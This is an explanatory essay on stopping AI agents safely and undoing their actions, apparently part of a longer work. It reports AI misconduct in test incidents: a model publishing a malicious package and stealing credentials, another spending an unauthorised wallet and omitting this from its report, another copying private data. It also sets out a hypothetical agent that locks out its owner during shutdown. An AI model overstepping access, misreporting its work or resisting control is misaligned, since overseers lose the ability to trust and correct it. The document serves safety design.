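Finally, nobody can write down U, the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that caution and vigilance both depend on U, and that a developer who had it could simply build an agent to maximise it. Their conditions are therefore more useful for judging a design than for building one. Carey and Everitt also leave open what "shut down" means for S, though they describe the ideal as an agent that ceases its influence on the world and "responsibly return[s] control back to the user". They note that turning off a system directly could be dangerous if it controlled an electricity network, and ineffective if it had outsourced its work to other agents.

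### The purchasing agent's safe state

On day 10, most of what the purchasing agent has started is safe to leave for a while. The owner should deal with the standing order, the lease and the nightly script soon, but waiting puts nobody at undue risk unless the pallets pile up in front of a fire exit.

Under Carey and Everitt's conditions, these effects bear on caution, since none of them is a subagent. The freight research is harder to classify. If the other company's AI service counts as a subagent, the purchasing agent has not fully shut down until the service stops too, which the agent can't guarantee. If it doesn't, the agent can meet the obedience condition while work it handed over continues. The classification hardly matters for safety, because a freight comparison that nobody reads does no harm.

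The customer database is the main problem. Suppose the firm sells food and the records include customers' allergies. Staff who look in the new system will find nothing for 4,000 customers and might conclude that those customers have no allergies. This is an undue risk to people who never dealt with the agent and may not know it exists.

One way to remove the risk is to finish the move. If the whole move takes six hours at a steady pace, copying the remaining 4,000 records will take another 2.4 hours. The other way is to send staff back to the old system, lock the new one and copy back any corrections they have made in it. If there are only 30 or 40 corrections, this might take minutes. A safe state doesn't require finishing the job, and the quicker way is also better here if the owner suspects that the agent has been corrupting the records.

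### Who decides what is safe

The owner can decide how much money to risk on a warehouse, but she might underestimate how much the database matters to customers with allergies. Waymo and San Francisco disagreed about the same question. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making. The city asked for compulsory emergency plans, which companies would have to discuss with affected agencies, test in joint exercises and update as their fleets grow.

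Waymo and the city both had interests at stake, since Waymo would have to carry out the plans and the city would gain influence over them. But the city has the stronger case here. A robotaxi company pays when its car moves and shouldn't have, and Cruise's experience showed how expensive that can be. When a car stays still, much of the harm falls on other people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. A company that chooses the fallback alone therefore has a reason to give those people too little weight. They can't take part in a decision that lasts two seconds, so their interests have to be considered earlier, when someone decides what the car will do by default.

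### When the agent is wrong or no safe state is available

An agent that judges for itself which state is safe can be wrong, as Cruise's software was, with nothing to make it pause. One response is to let an agent act only when it is confident enough. Suppose that waiting an hour for the owner costs the firm 10, and that continuing the database move costs nothing if the agent is working properly but 500 if it is corrupting records. Continuing without asking has the lower expected cost only if the chance of corruption is below 2%.

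This calculation is weak because the agent supplies the 2%. An agent that is corrupting records without noticing will probably estimate the chance as close to zero. A fixed rule, such as forbidding any change to customer data after a stop signal until the owner approves it, works better. The drawback is a longer wait whenever the agent was right.

Sometimes an agent can't reach a safe state. If it has to stop between packaging contracts and the firm has no packaging in stock, stopping halts deliveries, but signing the new contract lets an agent that the owner may not trust commit her money. The agent, or the program that stops it, then needs a ranking of the options that someone chose beforehand. It could place one small order with the old supplier, up to a fixed price, and alert the owner, which limits both the shortage and the amount a faulty agent could spend.

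Any scheme that lets an agent work towards a safe state also needs a deadline. Otherwise an agent that has a reason to continue, or has got stuck, could keep reporting that it isn't safe to stop yet. The owner might allow three hours for a database move that should take 2.4 hours. After that, a separate program halts the agent, whatever state the records are in. The agent must not be able to extend the deadline.

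## Cancelling, undoing and compensating for earlier actions

A safe state can leave many of the agent's actions in effect. On day 10 the firm could have one usable customer database and still be paying for a warehouse it doesn't want. If the owner regrets what the agent did, she can cancel it, undo it or compensate for it.

She can cancel actions that have not happened yet, and undo or compensate for those that have. Compensating means letting the earlier action stand and making up for it with a new one, such as a refund. Most of what the purchasing agent started needs more than one of the three.

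| Started by the agent | Cancel | Undo | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | The 20 pallets still to come | Return the unused pallets among the 10 delivered | Pay the supplier's return charges |
| Nightly script | Its future runs | Delete the script | Write to suppliers who prepared quotes for nothing |
| Database move | Copying the last 4,000 records | Copy staff corrections back, then delete the 6,000 copies | Contact customers whom staff served from incomplete records |
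| Freight research | The comparison, if it is unfinished | Not possible for details already shared | Pay for the work done |
| Warehouse lease | The remaining months, if the landlord agrees | Not possible, since the landlord holds a signed contract | Pay the landlord for ending it early |

Cancelling an action is usually easier than undoing it or compensating for it, but once a pallet has arrived, the owner has to return it instead. She also needs to check that a cancellation worked. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that when a safety alert marks a request as paused, this means only that the block was registered, not that the work stopped or that anyone reversed earlier actions.

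### When an action counts as reversible

Research on automated planning has a strict definition, which *POLAR* (2026) summarises. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it. If s is the state before action a, and a(s) is the state after it, then a is reversible in s if there is a sequence π such that

π(a(s)) = s.

Few purchases meet this standard. Suppose the firm has $5,000 and no pallets, and it buys one for $500. If the supplier takes the pallet back and refunds the price minus a $40 charge, the firm again has no pallets, but it has $4,960 instead of $5,000. An owner who asks for her agent's work to be undone therefore has to say which parts of the world she wants restored, and how closely.

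The definition also requires only that a suitable sequence exists, not that the agent or its owner can carry it out. For example, only the hosting firm could restore the database that the coding agent deleted.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into classes, from those that change nothing in the world, such as looking up a price, to irreversible ones, which are impossible or too expensive to compensate for. By this standard, whether the lease is reversible depends on the landlord's price. The owner can compensate him if he would release the firm for one month's rent, but if he wants all twelve, the lease is irreversible in practice.

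The paper also gives each task a ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is assumed to be known before the task begins. The ratio is useful for deciding how closely to supervise an agent, but a fixed number can't reflect deadlines. If the supplier accepts returns for seven days after delivery, on day 10 the owner can still return the eight pallets that arrived from day 3 onwards, but by day 13 she can return only five of them.

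### How a saga works

Database engineers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database may lock the affected data until the transaction ends, so other users have to wait. The wait is negligible for a payment that takes milliseconds, but not for a job that takes hours.

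In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking a long-running transaction into a chain of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions make up for those that did.

The purchasing agent could have organised the database move as a saga:

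1. It divides the 10,000 records into ten batches of 1,000. Copying each batch is one transaction, T₁ to T₁₀, and takes about 36 minutes.
2. It pairs each transaction with a compensating one, C₁ to C₁₀, which deletes that batch from the new system.
3. It copies the batches in order. Each finished batch is permanent, and staff can start using it straight away.
4. The stop signal arrives during the seventh batch. The database discards the incomplete batch automatically, so T₇ needs no compensation.
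5. The database system runs C₆, then C₅, and so on down to C₁, until the new system is empty again.

Undoing actions in reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent reserves packaging with a new supplier and then pays a deposit on the reservation. If it cancelled the reservation before recovering the deposit, it might have no basis for claiming the money back.

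A compensating transaction can't always just reverse the original, because other people can work between the steps. Staff could use the first six batches as soon as they arrived, and may have corrected some of the records. Deleting those batches would destroy any corrections, so C₁ to C₆ must first copy them back to the old system.

Completing the saga also satisfies the guarantee. If the stop had arrived during the tenth batch, finishing would have taken at most 36 minutes and might have been less trouble than removing nine batches. But the owner would want to finish only if she trusted the copying.

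The guarantee is weaker outside a database. A database system controls its own records and can delete them, but it can't make a landlord release a tenant or a supplier take back a pallet. In a saga that includes such steps, the compensation may fail, and somebody has to decide in advance what to do if it does.

### Sagas for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied the technique to groups of agents built on language models. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The agents book a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a flight home, and each booking has a matching cancellation. If the Cologne hotel falls through, the system can cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

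Chang and Geng describe full compensation as a return to the original state. Their example doesn't quite achieve this, because the airline charges fees for cancelling a flight, so the traveller ends up with no bookings and less than the original $5,000.

The most useful part of the design for shutdown is its record-keeping. The system stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines, prices and the reasons for each decision outside the agents' working memory. Chang and Geng say this makes compensation possible even when the agent that made a booking is no longer available. After halting the purchasing agent in place, its owner would need the same kind of record.

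In March 2025, Chang and Geng ran experiments that tested planning more than compensation. They compared their system with four models of the time on four of the eleven problems in REALM, a set of planning tests for groups of agents. In one problem, a family has to gather for Thanksgiving dinner at 6 pm, with somebody at home while the turkey cooks. Partway through, the father reports that his flight will land at 4 pm instead of 1 pm.

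The new schedule from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 broke four of the stated rules. It left the oven unattended from 2:30 pm, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, gave the side dishes 90 minutes when they needed two hours, and moved dinner to 6:30 pm. OpenAI's o1 met every constraint but added 30 minutes to a drive to allow for traffic. Chang and Geng's remedy was to save the state of the plan and the constraints outside the model, return to the last saved state when something changed, and have separate small agents check the new schedule.

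The results show why a model's memory is a poor place to keep a list of commitments, though companies have since replaced all four models with stronger ones. The results are weaker evidence about undoing actions, because returning a schedule to its last saved state changes the plan but doesn't move the father's plane. The problems also involved no real airline or hotel that might refuse a cancellation.

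### Returning to a saved copy

Other systems save copies of the agent's computer environment as it works and, if something goes wrong, restore an earlier copy instead of making compensating bookings. Programmers call this rollback.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's working memory and its environment together. The system keeps some information from the abandoned attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. According to the paper's review of earlier tools, WebRollback handles only web browsing, and DeltaBox restores an agent's files and running programs but doesn't manage how the agent recovers.

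*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent itself request a rollback. The agent's instructions tell it to do so when its recent actions repeat without progress, contradict what it has already established or rest on a mistaken assumption. The request must include a reason and can't directly change the environment.

These systems roll back so that the agent can try again, but after a stop signal people may not want another attempt. The saved copies could still be useful in a shutdown if a person could restore them without the agent's request, because the agent wouldn't ask for a rollback over a fault it doesn't recognise, such as a bias towards one supplier.

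POLAR describes a design called STRATUS, in which a separate agent undoes earlier actions. This agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses the most recent first. The system decides whether to keep or reverse a group of changes using a single score for the severity of the problem. This works only to the extent that the score covers everyone affected, and a score based on the firm's computers would not reflect any effect on the landlord.

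Rollback works best when everything the agent changed is inside the environment that the system saves. *Revisable by Design* separates what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world, and a mismatch between the two can be dangerous. Suppose the purchasing agent signed the lease on day 8, and a technician then restores the agent and its computer to their condition on day 5. The lease still exists, but the agent has no memory of it and may rent a second warehouse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) discusses one remedy, a system named ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

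### Stating in advance how to undo an action

Compensation and rollback are both easier if the agent knows before it acts which actions it could reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets toolmakers attach hints that mark a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. The protocol warns against trusting these hints unless they come from a trustworthy source.

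*Can You Undo It?* points out that the hints leave out what somebody would need to reverse an action. It proposes a fuller declaration, and the missing items are easy to fill in for the purchasing agent's pallets:

- The inverse is the action that reverses the original, here a return request to the supplier.
- Restoration authority is the permission to carry out the inverse, which might belong to the owner and not the agent.
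- The compensation cost is $40 a pallet.
- The retention window is how long the inverse remains available, here seven days.

POLAR rejects tool calls whose reversibility falls below a threshold. It works out sequences of actions that could reverse a call from an ontology, a structured description of the things an agent can act on and how they relate. The evaluated version checks a sequence against the information it has about the current state but doesn't simulate the full state after the action, so a reversal could pass the check and still fail when somebody tries it.

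A strict threshold would also prevent useful work, because the purchasing agent can't do its job without requesting quotes, and nobody can unsend those requests. Blocking makes more sense for actions that are both irreversible and costly, such as signing a lease, where the agent could ask the owner first.

### A package and some smart contracts

Two incidents from 2026, both during tests, show what an agent can leave behind in other people's systems.

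Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. Claude was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude found instructions telling the company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

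The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. The removal prevented further downloads but did not help the machines that had already run the code. One of them was a scanner at a security company, from which the code sent the company's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up. Claude used the credentials to get further into the company's systems.

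Removing the package therefore dealt with only one of its effects. Anthropic found the incident in late July while reviewing old test records, and notified the three organisations affected by this and two similar incidents. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and Anthropic said it was working with them on repairs. Its account doesn't cover what became of the collection point, or of the email and PyPI accounts Claude had registered.

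The other incident involved smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model deployed smart contracts on 26 June while updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The model used Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain whose currency has no real-world value, and paid from a wallet it had no permission to use. It reported the task as complete without mentioning the wallet.

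OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, three months later. The model had left behind the contracts and a wallet holding less than before. The Block's account mentions new safeguards against live internet access but doesn't mention removing the contracts, which may not be possible. Crypto News Australia's *OpenAI Launches EVMbench to Test AI's Ability to Secure Ethereum Smart Contracts* notes that smart contracts generally can't be changed once deployed. A developer who wants the option of disabling one has to write it into the contract beforehand, which is a small example of an abortable plan.

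The model got into the wallet with a publicly known recovery phrase, so if OpenAI tried to compensate the owner by sending the same amount of test currency back, anybody else could take it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model had reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". If so, there may be nobody to compensate, but otherwise the owner is the person entitled to decide whether a refund is enough.

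### Other people's reliance and knowledge

Undoing an agent's actions gets harder as other people adapt to them. By day 10, relying on promises made in the firm's name, the supplier may have bought materials for the remaining 20 pallets, and the landlord may have turned away another tenant. Returning the firm to its position before day 1 would then leave them worse off than if the agent had never acted, unless the firm pays them. A similar conflict arises in insolvency law, which can reverse payments that a company made before it failed.

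Information is even harder to take back, because nobody can make a person forget it or be sure of finding every copy. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, describes another OpenAI model that entered an organisation's internal system while looking for public data. The model made changes there and downloaded 147,451 rows from private tables. Reversing the changes did not end its access, and would not by itself have returned the data.

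A company can sometimes make leaked information useless. The security company in the Anthropic case can replace its stolen credentials so that the old ones no longer work. Customers can't change their allergies or purchase histories, so if the purchasing agent has sent customer records to an outside service, the firm can warn the customers and ask the service to delete the records, but it can't restore the customers' privacy.

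### Undoing as a new risk

Undoing ten days of work takes many more actions than stopping it. The owner, or whoever does it for her, would have to return eight pallets, negotiate with the landlord, write to every supplier the script has emailed, copy back the staff's corrections and delete 6,000 customer records. Each of these steps can go wrong, and deleting the records might itself be irreversible.

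Restoring a full backup needs fewer steps but affects more people. If the firm returned all its computers to their state before day 1, it would lose ten days of invoices, orders and messages that its staff produced without the agent. Much of the agent's work may also have been useful. An owner who stops the agent because it has reached its spending limit probably wants to keep the pallets.

Erasing an agent's effects can also erase the evidence of what it did. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers reported in September 2026 that they had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. They had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. If that history had been deleted too, outsiders would have had much less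 evidence. Anthropic likewise found its three incidents only because it could still search the records of 141,006 test runs.

The purchasing agent's script could also be evidence. If the owner suspects that the agent favoured one supplier, the script's list of addresses or the order history may show it. She should have somebody copy the script, the order history and the two customer databases before anyone deletes or restores anything. Copying them will use little of the seven days she has to return a pallet.

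## Plans that can be stopped at any point

How much the owner has to clean up after a stop depends largely on how the agent worked beforehand. The purchasing agent did not plan for a stop on day 10, and it could have done the same work in ways that left much less to cancel or undo.

### Shutdown buttons and abort buttons

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI told to paint a car pink. It does this by building tiny machines that copy themselves and then paint the car. If people press a shutdown button, the AI switches off or suspends itself, but the machines it has already made may carry on.

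An abort button would stop the machines too. For this to work, the AI must design them so that all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves whenever the AI receives the abort instruction. The AI should have to do as little as possible at that point. Nobody can add the abort button afterwards, because machines built without a way to destroy themselves could not respond to it.

Yudkowsky's condition is that the part of the plan already carried out and the abort must together have a minimal impact on the world. If a plan consists of the actions a₁ to aₙ, this means that for every step k there must be a short abort sequence bₖ such that

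I(a₁, …, aₖ, bₖ) ≤ ε,

where I measures the impact on the world and ε is the small amount of impact that people will accept. Because the condition applies at every step, a plan with a single bad moment fails it. Carey and Everitt's caution condition, which uses an average, could let the same plan through.

Aborting a plan does not require undoing everything it has done. The car may end up with one pink door, and the ten delivered pallets may stay in the firm's storeroom, as long as their impact is within ε. But the definition does not specify how to measure impact, so people who measure it differently will disagree about which plans are abortable.

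Self-copying machines are also hard to abort reliably. If there are a million of them and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to stop when instructed, the chance that at least one keeps running is about 63%. If that machine can still copy itself, it can rebuild the population. The same applies to a program that copies itself between computers, so an agent that needs an abortable plan should avoid making anything that copies itself.

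### An off-switch in everything the agent makes

Yudkowsky later made a broader demand in a list of safety principles for an AI built to do one limited task. He wrote the list for a work of fiction, as he explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. According to *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, the story is *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, whose characters plan how they would build such an AI in an emergency.

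The list copied in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* includes the principle that all of the AI's designs and strategies must contain an off-switch, so that people can abort them individually or all together with little impact from then on. Its example is an enchanted broom that fills a cauldron. An off-switch that stops only that broom isn't enough, because the broom may already have animated other brooms that have no off-switch, or set up some other automatic way of filling the cauldron.

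This goes further than the fourth desideratum of Soares and colleagues, which covers only sub-agents and successors. The purchasing agent's nightly script is neither, but the agent designed it, so it would need an off-switch. Separate switches would also help the owner, who may want to end the lease but keep the pallets.

The list specifies such an AI but doesn't explain how to build one. Its fictional engineers can easily make an AI that lets people press its off-switch and doesn't try to make them press it, whereas Soares and colleagues had no utility function that met all their conditions. Two other principles on the list would make aborting easier in practice. Every task should have limits on its time and effort, and an ordinary solution is better than a specially engineered one. An agent that hired a garage to paint the car would have no tiny machines to destroy if it had to abort.

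### Safe interruption points

An abort still requires someone or something to act after the stop signal. This may be impossible if the stop has cut off the agent's model, and unwise if the owner distrusts the agent. A safe interruption point avoids this problem because the agent can halt there without leaving anything important half done.

Every task has at least two safe interruption points, before it starts and after it ends. An agent can try to create more by dividing the task into parts, but the gap between two parts is safe only if people can work with what the agent has left there. Suppose the purchasing agent copies the customer records in ten batches and is stopped between the sixth and the seventh. No batch is half copied, but the new system still lacks 4,000 customers.

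A better plan would keep all staff on the old system until the agent had copied and checked every record, and then switch everyone to the new one at once. Until the switch, the new database would be a spare copy that nobody relied on, so the agent could stop at any record without harm. The firm would wait longer for its new system, and the agent would have to carry over any corrections staff made in the meantime.

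### Steps that finish completely or not at all

The switch works because it happens completely or not at all. Databases provide this guarantee through transactions, which the sagas described earlier also use. Outside a database, an agent can often get a similar result by changing the order of its steps. When it replaces the firm's packaging supplier, it can sign the new contract before cancelling the old one. A stop between the two steps leaves the firm with two suppliers instead of none, which costs money but doesn't halt deliveries.

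An agent can also stop after doing something but before recording it. If it pays an invoice and stops before noting the payment, whoever takes over may pay again. Engineers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, saving the number before sending the payment, and having the payment service ignore any second request with the same number. Whoever takes over can then safely repeat the request using the saved number.

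This method prevents half-finished changes, but it doesn't limit how long a finished step stays in force. Signing the lease took one step but bound the firm for a year.

### Authority that lapses unless somebody renews it

An agent can limit such commitments by making them short and renewing them as needed. The purchasing agent could have ordered five pallets at a time instead of 30 at once. A stop would then leave at most four pallets still to come, and a stop on day 10 would leave none, because the second order would have just finished. The agent could also have rented the warehouse by the month and given the nightly script an expiry date, after which the script would do nothing unless somebody extended it.

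An abort button works only if its instruction reaches every machine painting the car. If each machine instead stopped after an hour unless it received a renewal, it would stop even if the AI, the button and the network had all failed. Lu gives an example of a program that does the opposite, starting a task when it stops hearing from the agent.

A script's expiry date is useless if the script can extend it. If only the agent can extend it, the script stops soon after the agent does, but a misbehaving agent can keep the script running until someone stops the agent. Requiring the owner to approve each renewal prevents this, but it takes up her time, and she may start approving everything without looking.

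With short commitments, the supplier may also charge more per pallet for five pallets than for thirty, and the landlord may rent the warehouse to somebody else at the end of a month. Expiry dates can cause harm too. If staff logged in to the customer database through the agent's account, they would lose access to the allergy records when the account expired. Whoever sets an expiry date therefore has to check that the system will be safe after that date.

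### A cancel instruction that delegates must honour

The freight research needs a different arrangement because another company's AI service is doing it. The purchasing agent could have required the service, as a condition of the work, to accept a cancel instruction. The terms would need to give the job an identifier, state who may cancel it and how quickly the service must confirm, and require the service to pass the instruction on to anyone it had given part of the work.

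Timing matters here too, as with the queued reservation that Zhu and Wang describe. A remote worker should check for a cancellation both when it picks up the message from its queue and just before it acts. A cancellation that arrives after the second check will still be too late, but the gap between check and action is much shorter.

An agent can't impose these terms on everyone. It can choose services that accept them, and a human contractor may agree only in return for a cancellation fee. If a party refuses them, a duty to honour a stop has to come from the law.

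### The EU's stop requirement for smart contracts

The EU already has such a rule for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, in Article 36 of the Data Act (official text on EUR-Lex). The term in the Act is not limited to programs on a blockchain. The *smart contract* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, defines smart contracts as computer programs that automatically execute all or part of a contract. The rule could apply if the purchasing agent's firm used such a program to give the freight service access to its delivery records.

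The seller of the smart contract must ensure that there is a way to end its execution, and that it contains functions that can stop or interrupt it. If the contract has to be deactivated, it must also be possible to archive its code and transaction data. This matches the advice to save evidence before deleting anything.

But the rule doesn't give either party the power to stop a contract alone. According to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the requirement implies that the parties consent to a stop. The recital also excludes smart contracts that a company develops only for its own internal use. Requiring consent protects a party that relies on the contract, but it works poorly in an emergency unless the parties agree beforehand on when either of them may stop it.

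The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), the Commission argued that there are no harmonised standards, that key terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions, and that a mechanism for safe termination may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can change. Brando Benifei, who drafted the opinion, accepts that the legal uncertainty needs attention but wants to keep the article. He argues that deleting it would remove minimum safeguards and could leave a regulatory gap.

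Benifei has the better argument about the stop requirement. A contract on a permanent record can still have an off-switch if the developer writes one in before deploying it. Contracts that nobody is supposed to control are the difficult case, and a narrower exemption could cover them. The Commission's complaint about undefined terms is stronger, but it is a reason to define those terms.

The requirement still stood in late October 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported a week later that this position was not final law, and that the Parliament still had to adopt its own before the two could negotiate.

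### Experiments on interrupted agents

Even a well-designed plan is of little use if the agent loses track of it when somebody interrupts. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with 165 web tasks on five kinds of site, including an online shop, a map and a forum. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to split each task into an opening request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail, then checked the results by hand.

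For each task, the researchers first ran the agent on only the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message after 60% of those actions, and let the agent continue. An agent succeeded if it met the final version of the request.

The researchers tested six models. When the message added a requirement, these were their success rates within 30 further actions:

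| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% |

Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. The agents took roughly as many actions as they did without the message but produced more text, an average of 38 to 1,699 extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

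The results don't show that the interruption caused all the failures. The comparison runs never received the added requirement, so they don't show how often the same agents would have succeeded with the full request from the start. All six models are also now well behind the best available.

Voice agents face a similar problem. *IHBench* (2026) describes an agent explaining an insurance claim when the customer interrupts to correct an address. The agent has to stop talking, record the correction, avoid repeating what the customer has already heard and resume at the right step. Earlier tests mostly measured whether a model could detect an interruption and react in time. An agent may do both perfectly and still lose its place, much as an agent may stop when told to without stopping safely.

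Both benchmarks concern users who want the agent to carry on. The interruptions in the web tasks left all earlier progress valid, but a stop signal can turn a half-finished change into a problem. There seems to be no published experiment that stops language-model agents partway through realistic work and counts what they have left half done. Researchers could use Zou and colleagues' method to do this, replaying each run, halting it after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its actions, and having people judge whether they could safely take over from each point.

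### What an agent learns from interruptions

"Safe interruptibility" is about learning, not the property that such an experiment would measure, though the name suggests otherwise. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong introduced it in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, people switch the robot off and bring it inside. This reduces what the robot earns outdoors, so it may learn to stay indoors, though nobody meant to teach it that.

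An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best if there were no further interruptions. This can depend on a small detail of how the agent learns. Suppose the purchasing agent can open talks with supplier A for a deal worth 10, or with supplier B for a deal worth 12. The owner interrupts half of the talks with B before the agent signs, and interrupted talks are worth nothing.

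- Sarsa, a standard learning method, values a step by what the agent really does next. It values opening talks with B at 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, so the agent learns to prefer A.
- Q-learning, another standard method, values a step by the best action available next. It values opening talks with B at 12, so the agent still prefers B.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including enough exploration, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

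Safe interruptibility is useful because an agent without it may learn to avoid situations where people step in. But it doesn't make a stop harmless. A Q-learning agent could be safely interruptible and still leave 4,000 customers out of the new database. It may even be less prepared for a stop than an agent without the property, because it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again and so has no reason to make an interruption less harmful.

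### When checkpoints are worth their cost

Suppose a job has ten steps, and a stop partway through costs the owner 100. The agent could instead create a safe interruption point after every step, by saving its progress in a form that somebody else could use. Each of these checkpoints costs 0.2, so the ten cost 2, and they reduce the loss from a stop to 4. If p is the chance of a stop during the job, the expected costs are

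without checkpoints: 100p
with checkpoints: 2 + 4p.

Checkpoints are worth using when 100p is greater than 2 + 4p, where p is the chance of interruption, so p must be greater than 2/96, or about 2.1%. At the 2.5% chance of interrupting the six-hour database move, the expected loss is 2.5 without checkpoints and 2.1 with them. At a 10% chance, it is 10 without them and 2.4 with them. The calculation slightly overstates the overhead of checkpoints, because a job that stops early doesn't need all ten, but correcting for this barely changes the threshold.

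The agent could also create fewer checkpoints. Suppose that creating one after every second step costs 1 in total and leaves a loss of 8 if the agent is stopped. This has a lower expected cost than ten checkpoints if p, the chance of a stop, is below 25%, and a lower expected cost than none if p is above about 1.1%. So the best number of checkpoints often depends on how likely a stop is. Monitors tend to stop agents during risky work, so the average chance of a stop underestimates the chance during a job such as moving customer data.

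The threshold also depends on whose losses the agent counts. If half of the loss falls on customers and the agent counts only the firm's half, it counts a loss of 50 from a stop without checkpoints and 2 with them, and the threshold rises to 2/48, or about 4.2%. At a 2.5% chance of a stop, the agent would leave out checkpoints that are worth having when everyone's losses are counted.

An agent that plans as if nobody will ever stop it sets p, the probability of a stop, to zero. It then expects to lose 0 by leaving out the checkpoints and 2 by including them, so it leaves them out, however likely a stop really is. The correction that Soares and colleagues examined produces an agent like this.

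The owner can avoid this by taking the choice away from the agent. She can make the checkpoints part of the job, so that a database move without them doesn't count as finished, or give the agent a copying tool that saves a usable record after every batch. She should also occasionally stop the agent without warning and ask a staff member to take over, because the agent might otherwise meet the requirement with records that nobody else can use.

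## Writing an objective for an agent that has been told to stop

Checkpoints, expiry dates and cancel instructions protect against problems the owner has foreseen, and the shutdown utility function, U_S, is supposed to cover the rest. It takes over when the stop signal arrives, and if it works, a harmless shutdown scores higher than anything else the agent could do. Such a function is hard to write even for an agent that has not started anything yet.

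### Switching off and doing nothing else

In *Shutdown utility function*, an article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky describes the problem of finding a utility function under which a capable agent switches itself off harmlessly and does nothing else. The problem is hard, even though any computer can turn itself off, because an agent that scores points for staying off has a reason to guard against a restart, however unlikely. In the article's example, the AI builds another system before shutting down, and that system takes over all the matter in the universe and uses it to make sure the AI never runs again. Yudkowsky also wants to rule out a hidden copy that carries on with the AI's previous goal.

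The purchasing agent could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose U_S is the probability that its program isn't running a year from now. If it just switches off, the probability is 0.95, because the owner might restart it. If it first deletes the backups and changes her password, the probability is 0.99. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the second option, so the agent locks the owner out of her computer before shutting down.

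A reader commenting on the page suggested a function that is satisfied once the chance of the power-off routine running exceeds 99.999%, but added that an AI might get around this by copying itself. The threshold removes any reward for raising the chance further, but it also gives every plan above 99.999% the same score, whether or not the plan includes a copy.

The harmlessness must also come from the agent's objective, not from a lack of ability. A rock never does anything harmful after a stop signal, but not because of its utility function. Arbital therefore asks for a function that works in a generally intelligent agent, one that would be making paperclips if it had a paperclip-making utility function instead. Today's purchasing agent can't take over any matter, but the owner can't infer from this that its U_S is safe.

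The function should also be "omni-safe", meaning that the AI would still shut down safely if it could bring about any outcome in a single action. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky imagines that an AI suddenly knows everything and can do anything. If the result would be bad, the AI had been safe only because it lacked knowledge and power, and its builders should have written a different program.

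No real agent will be omnipotent, so the test may reject objectives that would be safe in practice, but nobody has to guess which actions the agent will discover. For a purchasing agent with a short list of tools, it may be enough to check U_S against everything those tools can do, if somebody repeats the check whenever the agent gets a new tool.

U_S has to favour harmless behaviour after the stop signal. If it made all outcomes equally good, the agent would have no reason to resist or to prevent a restart, but it would have no reason to switch off either. Ordering another pallet would score the same as stopping, and the theory doesn't determine which the agent would do. Arbital warns that the AI's internal systems might continue under their own inertia, and that the resulting behaviour could be coherent and harmful.

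### The abort utility function

An abort utility function would go further than U_S by having the agent safely abort all its previous plans and actions with little impact on the world, then suspend itself to disk with its log files intact. With a reliable button for switching to this function, people could call off everything the agent was doing at any time. Arbital describes this as the harder problem and recommends working on the shutdown function first.

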